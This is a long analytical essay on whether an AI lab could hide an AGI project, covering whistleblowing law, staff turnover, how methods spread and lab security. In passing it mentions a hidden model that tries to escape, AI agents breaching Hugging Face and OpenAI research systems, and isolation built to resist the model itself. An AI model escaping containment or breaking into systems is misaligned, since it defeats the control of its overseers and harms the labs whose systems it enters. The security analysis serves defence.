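The July letter shows how many people will object in public without giving away a secret. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it after the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang later counted 1,386 names, including her own. The signers asked for government action to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. They needed no inside information to make this case, and a rival would have learned nothing about any company's models from the letter.

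Coxon revealed a little more. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he probably knew a good deal that competitors would want. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he repeated phrases he had heard from colleagues, such as "endgame" and "crunch time". These remarks disclosed what people at Anthropic thought, but not how capable its unreleased models were or how they worked.

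Jacob Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. The Hugging Face break-in had already put them under pressure, so his posts were not the only cause. Still, an employee who can get this much attention without leaking has less reason to leak.

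Other employees complain only inside the company. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people who said staff began warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some details became public only in autumn 2026, after federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in a conference room. An internal complaint can therefore stay secret for years, even when the people who made it think the company ignored them.

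Whistleblowers go to someone with the authority to act. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning the authorities. Such complaints can stay confidential, but this one soon reached the press.

| What the employee does | Example | What outsiders learned about unreleased models |
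|---|---|---|
| Objects in public | The July 2026 letter, Coxon's resignation | Almost nothing beyond how worried staff were |
| Complains inside the company | Security warnings at OpenAI | Nothing at the time |
| Reports to an authority | The 2024 complaint to the SEC | Nothing, since it concerned staff agreements |
| Leaks to a reporter | The story about Astra's design | Part of how one model worked |

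A researcher who first complains to a manager may later sign a letter, resign or call a reporter. If the lab is hiding the existence of an AGI project, a public resignation can damage that secrecy even if the researcher reveals no details, because reporters will ask why the researcher left.

### What holds people back

Money is the most obvious restraint. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and believed he was giving up millions of dollars. TIME reported that William Saunders, another safety researcher, signed when he left in February 2024. After Vox exposed the terms that May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back the shares of people who criticised it, and told Saunders it didn't intend to enforce his agreement. He still thought he might lose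 access to his shares for speaking to TIME.

Coxon had less to lose. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that employees don't own their shares until they have stayed for six. The senior people who would know most about a hidden AGI project would usually own far more. But a company has the most leverage over employees with shares when it controls whether they can sell. If Anthropic goes public, its staff will be able to sell their shares for money that the company can't easily take back.

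OpenAI's change of policy on criticism left in place its confidentiality agreements, which are a separate restraint. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the labs to stop banning criticism and to let staff report concerns to board members, regulators and independent organisations. They also asked companies to protect some leaks by not punishing people who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter.

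Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences. If managers think a safety researcher may go to the press, they will show that person less. The signers could answer that this trust is useful only if leaders act on what they hear in private. Both concerns would be stronger in a hidden AGI project, because its leaders would rely on a few insiders to find problems and outsiders would have no other source of warnings.

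Loyalty and fear also matter, but are harder to measure. Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. People who can argue openly may feel less need to leak. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies have a reason to permit this, because they fear that staff who come to see them as "the bad guys" will leave and that others won't want to join. If dismissals make people afraid to argue, some will fall silent and others may decide that leaking anonymously is safer than signing a letter.

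### What the law protects

California gives staff at frontier labs the clearest protection in the United States. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

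These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They would probably protect an evaluator who found that a hidden model had tried to escape, but perhaps not a pretraining researcher who heard about it from a colleague. They also don't cover reports to journalists. An employee could use SB 53 to tell part of the government about an AGI project without the public learning of it.

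The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect people who go public, for example when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public or when the authorities have failed to act on a report. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and it might not cover a model that a lab used only internally, so someone who revealed such a model might have no breach to report. A researcher in San Francisco would mostly have to rely on American law.

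The United States still has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

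If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Twenty House Democrats already asked OpenAI's chief executive in October to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

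Older federal laws offer some help. People can report suspected securities fraud to the SEC, which could matter if a lab hid AGI from its investors. Federal law also gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But building AGI in secret isn't illegal in itself, so the employee would need to identify a rule the lab had broken, even though they might fear the system because no rule covers it.

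### Would anyone believe a warning?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, imagines an AI researcher who announces online that the intelligence explosion has started. Its author expects people to dismiss claims that a model can design biological weapons or greatly speed up research, because they have heard so much hype. The "right to warn" signers faced a related problem in 2024, when Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they had accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signers were protesting, among other things, confidentiality agreements that made their case harder to prove.

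An employee's claim that their lab has hidden AGI is stronger evidence when employees are much more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a lab has hidden AGI. If employees are ten times as likely to make this claim when it is true, one such claim should raise the estimate to about 34%. If hype and pranks make false claims so common that the ratio falls to two, the same claim should raise it to only about 10%. Two independent witnesses at the higher ratio should raise it to about 84%, but two people repeating the same rumour are little better evidence than one.

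A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a lab could exploit this by arranging a steady supply of fake leaks about intelligence explosions, so that the public ignored a real one. The commenter wondered whether some strange anonymous accounts posting about OpenAI were doing this, but had no evidence and thought they might be "random shitposters". If enough strangers invented rumours for fun, they would have the same effect without the lab's involvement.

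An insider could overcome this with better proof. The commenter suggests copies of the model's research, logs that show it working without help, or a large amount of internal correspondence. But the evidence that would persuade the public is often what would help a competitor most, and copying it creates a record that could identify the person who took it. An insider might instead ask a reporter for a problem that no released model could solve and send back an answer that experts could check. That would reveal no design secrets, but a lab that logged every use of its system could find out who had submitted the problem.

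A regulator or board member needs less proof from the insider, because they may be able to demand records and question other staff. Naming the right log or meeting could be enough for them to start investigating. The forum post's author became somewhat more hopeful after this discussion, and advised insiders to decide in advance what would make them speak, whom they would contact and what evidence that person would need.

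Witnesses can also be more credible when they have something to lose by speaking. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger, who still worked there, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what the builders of AI believed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger also admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for the underlying problem. Outsiders could therefore be fairly sure that people at the company were afraid. They had much less reason to infer that it was hiding something, since Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted him as worrying about what the pressure would lead to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have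 to cut corners".

### What people do when leaders overrule them

Outsiders can't judge how much disagreement threatens a secret without knowing whether dissenters stay in the group that knows it and what they do after losing an argument. The Manhattan Project provides two examples of dissenters keeping silent. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb, and kept his reasons from his colleagues there. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed Leo Szilard's petition urging President Truman to restrict the bomb's use. They sent it through official channels, and when it didn't reach him before the attack on Hiroshima, none of them had taken it to the newspapers. However, these dissenters were living through a war and faced legal penalties far worse than dismissal.

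In 2026, Coxon resigned and spoke out without revealing technical secrets, while Hubinger voiced similar fears and kept his job. But Anthropic said openly that it was building powerful AI, so neither had to decide whether to expose a project the company denied having.

Labs could collect better evidence by looking back at their most closely held projects. For each one, they could compare the share of project staff who had previously raised safety concerns with the share across the company. A much lower share on the project would suggest that managers were choosing people who would stay quiet, or that worried employees were avoiding the work. Labs could also count how many objectors later kept their access, changed teams, resigned, went to a regulator or spoke to a reporter. An auditor would have to do the counting, because employees might not trust the company with this information.

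A few objectors could make a leak much more likely. Suppose that a project of 50 people includes five who object to it, and the leaders overrule them. If each has a 10% chance of telling an outsider within six months, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. For the other 45, at the illustrative rate of three leaks per thousand people a year, the chance over the same six months is about 7%. The leaders would be tempted to remove the five, but the five would already know what they had objected to and could still reveal it.

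## What researchers take with them when they leave

An employee who resigns after losing an argument about safety, or to take a better offer, can leave without telling anyone what the lab is doing. They may start work at a competitor within days, and the competitor can gain a good deal even if they keep every promise they made to their old lab.

### Skill, results and files

Researchers who leave a lab take their general skills with them, such as knowing how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from crashing, and no employer can ask for those back. They may also take files, which belong to the lab. What they learned from the lab's own research falls between the two. It includes which methods worked, which failed, and that a particular result is possible.

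Files are the easiest thing for a lab to protect, because copying them usually leaves a trace. A lab can also identify a successful method and forbid researchers to describe it. Knowledge of what failed is harder to protect. American trade-secret law can cover it, but the lab would have to base its case on experiments that the rival didn't run.

The hardest knowledge to protect is that something can be done, because a departing researcher can reveal it without saying it. If a researcher from a leading lab argues for one line of work over another, new colleagues will guess why.

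This knowledge can also be the most useful to a rival. Suppose a rival can think of ten ways to produce some ability, of which at most one works. Testing each costs $50 million, and success would be worth $1 billion. If the rival thinks there is only a 20% chance that any of the ten works, the search has an expected value of $200 million and an expected cost of about $455 million, so it isn't worth funding. Once the rival knows that one of them works, success is certain and the average cost falls to $275 million. The search is then worth starting even without further details, though a list of six failures would cut the average cost to $125 million, and the name of the right method would cut it to $50 million.

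The example assumes that the rival has already thought of the right approach. If it hasn't, it needs somebody who remembers the details.

### Who moved, and why

In the best-known case, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They have said they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's direction and wanted to pursue their own view of how to develop AI safely. The founders included Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped work out how a language model improves as it grows. Competitors could read that research, which OpenAI had published, but few had people who had used it to build the largest language model of its day.

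OpenAI lost another group in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, resigned in May and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. He made no public complaint, though the new company said its business model would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. But Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Leike went to Anthropic.

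Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by late August. He described those who left as "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. The count is his own, and he was a critic of the company by then.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. She then founded Thinking Machines, largely with former OpenAI staff, and raised about $2 billion in July 2025. In January 2026 several of those staff returned to OpenAI, including Barret Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that new labs find it hard to compete with established ones. Their return also meant that people who knew Thinking Machines' plans now worked for its larger rival.

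Meta's 2025 recruiting drive relied mainly on money. Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them because he thought it unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. Meta also hired Daniel Gross about a year after he had co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The Wall Street Journal had reported a few months earlier that the company had about 20 employees. Even a lab that small, with one stated goal and plenty of money, couldn't keep all its founders.

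Google lost the most prominent people in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported both moves in the same week. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to start a company called Discovery Loop.

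*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports several reasons for leaving, based on interviews with five current and former staff: cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini.

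Secrecy may have driven some of them out. DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Tom Hurd, whose firm Zeki Data analyses the movement of technical staff, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses had grown over the same period. The timing doesn't show that the rules caused the departures, and the staff gave several other reasons. But many scientists value publishing, and one who is frustrated at being stopped can take the unpublished work to a rival.

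### How often people leave

No lab publishes the rate at which researchers leave. The best figures come from two firms that compile them from public information.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff in its sample for two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta, and reports that the sample covered people hired between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse (Fortune, 2025). A small company recruiting from larger ones would show similarly lopsided ratios even if it were only moderately attractive. SignalFire invests in start-ups and uses the report to advertise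 its data platform.

Zeki's figures, which Nolan published in August 2026, are more recent and cover only research and advanced engineering. The firm tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to one in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly two to one in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits from attention to the talent war, and it says it may undercount people. Neither firm would count anyone who omits a secret project from their public profile.

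A high ratio of arrivals to departures can mean that few people leave or that the company is hiring very fast. Combining the ratio with staff growth separates the two. Zeki says OpenAI's research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year, so a group of 100 would gain 97 people in a year. If 5.7 people arrive for each one who leaves, there is a net gain of 4.7 per departure, so about 21 people would have left, or roughly 14% of the average headcount. The same calculation for Anthropic, which grew by 152% a year, gives about 4%. Both estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone.

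The table applies these rates to a group of people who know about a hidden project, assuming they leave at the same rate as everyone else.

| Lab and method | Share leaving each year | Leavers in six months from 200 insiders | Leavers in six months from 20 insiders | Chance that none of the 20 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from two-year retention | 11% | 11 | 1.1 | 33% |
| DeepMind, from two-year retention | 12% | 12 | 1.2 | 29% |
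| OpenAI, from two-year retention | 18% | 19 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Meta, from two-year retention | 20% | 21 | 2.1 | 11% |
| Anthropic, from hiring ratio and growth | 4% | 4 | 0.4 | 66% |
| OpenAI, from hiring ratio and growth | 14% | 15 | 1.5 | 22% |

A group of 200 people would almost certainly lose someone at any of these rates. A group of 20 would probably lose someone at OpenAI, but at Anthropic that depends on which estimate is more accurate.

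The AlphaFold team offers a rough check on SignalFire's figure for the whole lab. According to Zeki, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind by August 2026, about five years after it appeared. That is about 11% a year, close to SignalFire's figure, even though the team had done some of the most celebrated work in the field.

Not everyone who leaves joins a competitor. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, or 60% in total. If the same share applied to leavers from a group of 20 insiders at DeepMind, the chance that none of the 20 joined those three rivals within six months would be a little under 50%. With 200 insiders, about seven would join them in the same period.

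The sums also depend on people leaving independently, which they often don't. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic shortly after he left. At SignalFire's rate for OpenAI, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but by Kokotajlo's count the AGI safety staff lost about 14. When people leave in groups, a small circle is more likely to lose no one in six months, but also more likely to lose several members at once.

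### What a departure reveals by itself

Researchers can leave a lab without revealing its secrets, but outsiders learn that they have gone and, before long, where. Recruiters and competitors can add up these moves. Among people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 19.2% specialised in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of those who joined, while the lab gained people in robotics. A competitor could guess from this where DeepMind was expanding, but not how good any of its models were.

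Outsiders can conclude little about how close a lab is to AGI from the fact that researchers leave. Some may reason that staff wouldn't leave a lab that was about to build it. But Kokotajlo suspected that his colleagues were leaving OpenAI in 2024 because it was "fairly close" to AGI and wasn't ready for it. Someone who thought AGI was decades away could explain the same resignations by better pay or boredom. Most leavers also wouldn't know about a siloed project, so their decision to leave isn't evidence of whether one exists.

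Outsiders would learn more from a resignation if they knew which researchers were in on the secret project. If a rival lab noticed that four specialists in one technique had disappeared from public view, and one of them later came onto the job market, it would have good reason to interview that person.

### What the law can stop

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a lab can't stop a researcher from joining a competitor, because Section 16600 of the state's business code voids non-compete agreements. Two laws that took effect in 2024 let employees sue over such clauses and extended the ban to agreements signed in other states, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*.

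TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes clauses that keep DeepMind staff in Britain from joining rivals for months if they worked on projects such as Gemini. Some senior researchers spend a year on paid "garden leave", during which they can't take another job. A former employee called a year "forever in AI", and it is longer than Kokotajlo's three to nine months.

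English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) explains that a confidentiality clause may not be enough because sensitive knowledge can be hard to separate from an employee's accumulated experience. But the British government plans to restrict non-competes across the economy. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that ministers haven't chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold, and will give details in early 2027. They will also consult on other restrictive practices, which the firm expects to include notice periods and garden leave.

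A lab that can't delay a departing researcher can still sue over trade secrets, but it has to show more than that a rival hired someone who knew the secrets. In a California case that Apple won as the defendant, the court said that suing former employees for using their own knowledge would be "equivalent to retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete".

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the case in February 2026, saying that xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who left for it at around the same time (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). xAI then made a narrower claim that an engineer named Xuechen Li had disclosed training techniques for its Grok 4 model during a recruiting presentation at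 OpenAI.

The judge dismissed that version in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She held that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a disclosure or knew it was hearing trade secrets. She also held that even if Li had disclosed them, listening passively wouldn't make OpenAI liable. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs.

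Mondaq concludes that candidates who volunteer a former employer's secrets risk liability themselves, but don't necessarily expose the company interviewing them. A rival that then used the secrets could still be liable, but the candidate's former lab would first have to find out, and rivals keep their choice of experiments secret.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July, alleges that a former engineer downloaded dozens of confidential files after he left and that recruiters asked candidates to bring actual parts to interviews. The allegations concern hardware, and OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. But the complaint is stronger than one about remembered ideas, because a court can examine downloads and physical parts.

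Prosecutors had that kind of evidence against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who uploaded confidential files on how the company's AI chips and supercomputers worked to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. While still employed at Google, he founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of that company's documents on Google's system: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

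Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

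His sentence came more than three years after his last upload. A lab that needs six months of secrecy can't rely on a court to restore it, though fear of prosecution may stop people from taking files. Suing also risks exposing a hidden project, because the lab would have to tell a court, even if partly under seal, that it had something valuable enough to steal.

### How fast methods spread

Rivals often catch up quickly, as we would expect if departing researchers carry so much with them. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. About 11 weeks later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

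Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The o1 case is consistent with that estimate.

But these gaps begin when the public first sees a model. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI had convincing results with reasoning models more than a year before it released o1. Several senior people left during that time, but no rival released a comparable model first. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both joined Anthropic before o1 appeared, but Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025, a month after DeepSeek.

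DeepSeek probably owed little to people who had left OpenAI. Fortune notes that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek don't compete for the same staff as the leading American ones. Yet DeepSeek released a reasoning model before Anthropic, which had hired Leike and Schulman from OpenAI, while DeepSeek is not known to have hired any senior staff from there. The comparison is only suggestive, because Leike and Schulman may not have known the important details or may have kept them to themselves, and Anthropic could have had a reasoning model long before it chose to release one.

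How quickly rivals copy a model doesn't show how much former employees helped them, because they could have caught up just as quickly by learning in other ways. OpenAI published charts showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so rivals knew which approach to try. DeepSeek was already working on the problem, having described its own reinforcement-learning method in a paper seven months before o1 came out. Rivals can also train on a model's answers. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning partly to prevent this, and later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers said they hadn't done so deliberately for R1.

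If a model stays inside the lab, rivals have no launch charts to study or answers to copy. They would have to discover the method themselves, steal it, or learn it from someone who had been there. Epoch's four months therefore probably underestimates how long a lab could keep a hidden method to itself, and the history of o1 suggests a year is possible. Without launch charts or answers to learn from, a larger share of whatever did leak would have to come through people.

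### Could a small circle stay together?

A lab hiding AGI would have unusually good ways to keep people. It could give those who knew about the project large share grants that they would lose by leaving early, and offer them the most interesting work in the field. The wish to own shares before a company goes public, which drew people away from DeepMind, also gives staff at OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to stay. Rivals that didn't know about the project wouldn't know which people to recruit.

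The project would also be short. At Anthropic's 11% yearly departure rate, a circle of 20 has a 57% chance of losing nobody in three months and a 33% chance in six. At the 4% rate, the three-month chance is 82%.

Even when someone leaves, a rival needs time to benefit. Someone who leaves at a random point in a six-month project leaves, on average, three months before it ends. DeepSeek took more than four months to match o1, even after OpenAI had shown publicly that it worked. A competitor that hired one leaver could easily still be running experiments when the secret no longer mattered. In London, garden leave might keep that person from working for the rival that whole time.

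Shares are less effective at keeping people quiet if they think the project is dangerous, as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-criticism agreement showed. Garden leave doesn't do much to stop them either, because they can still talk to reporters while barred from starting a new job. A small, well-paid team could probably keep its methods from rivals for six months. Its ability to also hide the project's existence from the public would depend on why any members left.

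Methods that labs have already kept private would provide better evidence. For each one, an auditor could list everyone who knew it, note who left and where they went, and check whether the new employer began similar work soon after they arrived. The auditor should also check rivals that hired nobody from the project. If the rivals that hired a leaver started months earlier than the others, before anything was public, secrets are leaking from small groups when people change jobs. If all the rivals started at about the same time, publication and independent discovery probably explain most of the spread.

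Britain may soon provide a natural experiment in how methods spread between labs. Some DeepMind researchers in London wait up to a year before joining a rival, while their colleagues in California can move at once. If methods spread through people who change jobs, techniques known only to London teams should reach competitors later than techniques known in both places, and that difference should shrink if Parliament limits the waiting period.

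## What internal security can hold

A lab can limit how much people learn about the project, since they will still know it when they leave. It can also make files hard to copy and watch for people who try. These measures protect model weights much better than ideas, and most of them slow the lab's own research.

### The tools and what they cost

Siloing hides a project's methods and, if the lab does it strictly, the project's existence. Conjecture, a London AI company, published its own siloing rules in 2022. It labels every project secret, private or public. Each secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and they may tell colleagues only that they are working on something secret. Where possible, they share information aloud rather than in writing. Staff also mustn't let outsiders know that the company is interested in someone else's published technique, because that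 would draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will. But it designed its secrecy policy to prevent accidental leaks, not to resist spies.

A lab can restrict access to code more easily than it can control what staff tell each other. Many software companies, including Google, keep most of their code in one shared store, or "monorepo", so engineers can find, reuse and fix one another's work. With separate repositories, a thief who takes over one employee's account gets only part of the code, but engineers have a harder time sharing work and may build the same thing twice. Conjecture restricts access to whole repositories because individual ideas are too hard to keep track of. This hides more than necessary, but it leaves staff with fewer secrets to remember.

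Access logs record who opened which file. They help a lab find a thief afterwards, but theft by someone with permission to open a file can look like ordinary work. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, took files for about a year. According to his indictment, he pasted their contents into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said in *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* that he was also secretly working for two Chinese companies. A lab could also copy the two-person rule that intelligence agencies adopted after Snowden. The rule forces a thief to find an accomplice, but it slows honest employees down.

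Vetting is meant to keep such people out, but it can't reveal what someone will decide to do after joining. It also takes time and shrinks the pool of recruits, particularly if the lab wants government clearances, which researchers who aren't American citizens generally can't get.

Software on work laptops can catch an employee copying files to a memory stick or a personal account, but not photographing the screen with a private phone. When OpenAI investigated the Astra leak, it had to ask its researchers to unlock their own phones. Employees who feel watched may also become less willing to raise problems.

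The strongest protection for weights is to keep them on isolated machines that have no internet connection and that few people can reach. The lab then has to inspect and carry in every piece of software the researchers need. The isolation also has to withstand attacks by the model itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes how the agents that attacked Hugging Face also got into OpenAI's research infrastructure by combining several weaknesses, some previously unknown.

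### A large file and a short sentence

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The lab has to let the model's answers out of the machines that run it, but it can limit how much data leaves each second. If 50 people use a hidden model and each reads its answers at five words, or about 30 characters, a second, the machines need to send out only 1,500 characters a second. At that rate, a thief would need 21 years to get the weights out, but only a tenth of a second to send a 150-character sentence describing how the lab trained the model.

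Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, saying that the weights' large size gives the defender an advantage. A lab that hides its model can set a much lower limit than one that sends answers to millions of customers, so in this respect secrecy makes weights easier to guard. This benefit of secrecy shrinks if AI agents do most of the research and their work has to leave the isolated machines. If the agents sent out a hundred times as much data as the 50 readers need, the 21 years would fall to 11 weeks.

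No such limit works on ideas that employees carry home in their heads, but some companies still keep such ideas secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in 2024, gives the example of quantitative trading firms in Situational Awareness, a series of essays he published that June. These firms keep their methods from competitors even though, he was told, an hour's conversation could wipe out a firm's advantage. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and thinks the lab could vet, silo and monitor them closely.

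The comparison somewhat overstates how well labs can keep secrets. Trading firms commonly use long non-compete agreements, which California doesn't enforce. Some lab employees also think AGI might kill everyone, which gives them a reason to leak that employees at trading firms rarely have.

### What the labs have in place

Reuters described years of internal warnings about OpenAI's security in a November 2026 report, carried by NDTV. Some staff had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which are widely used for storing code and for office chat. The monorepo's complexity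 may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true, because an employee could learn from the monorepo which projects existed and much about how they worked without being able to rebuild a model.

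Outsiders got into the monorepo too. Reuters reported that in July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to some of the company's internal systems. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that independent researchers also found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications. These researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded them.

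In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI also began using AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security. Three people told Reuters that the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test models. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

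Anthropic has had a similar break-in. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked the company's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. That statement doesn't establish whether Cathedral learned anything about unreleased models. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that it would work with Cathedral to test its own defences.

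Google has defended itself against state hackers for longer than either company has existed. In 2010 it disclosed that some of its intellectual property had been stolen in an attack from China, and it then rebuilt its network to check every user and device, including those inside its offices. Ding still got files out because he was an employee and could pass those checks.

### The recorder behind the television

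In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account that follows comes from prosecutors and the company.

OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near it about six times that month, though he wasn't authorized to use the room. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television.

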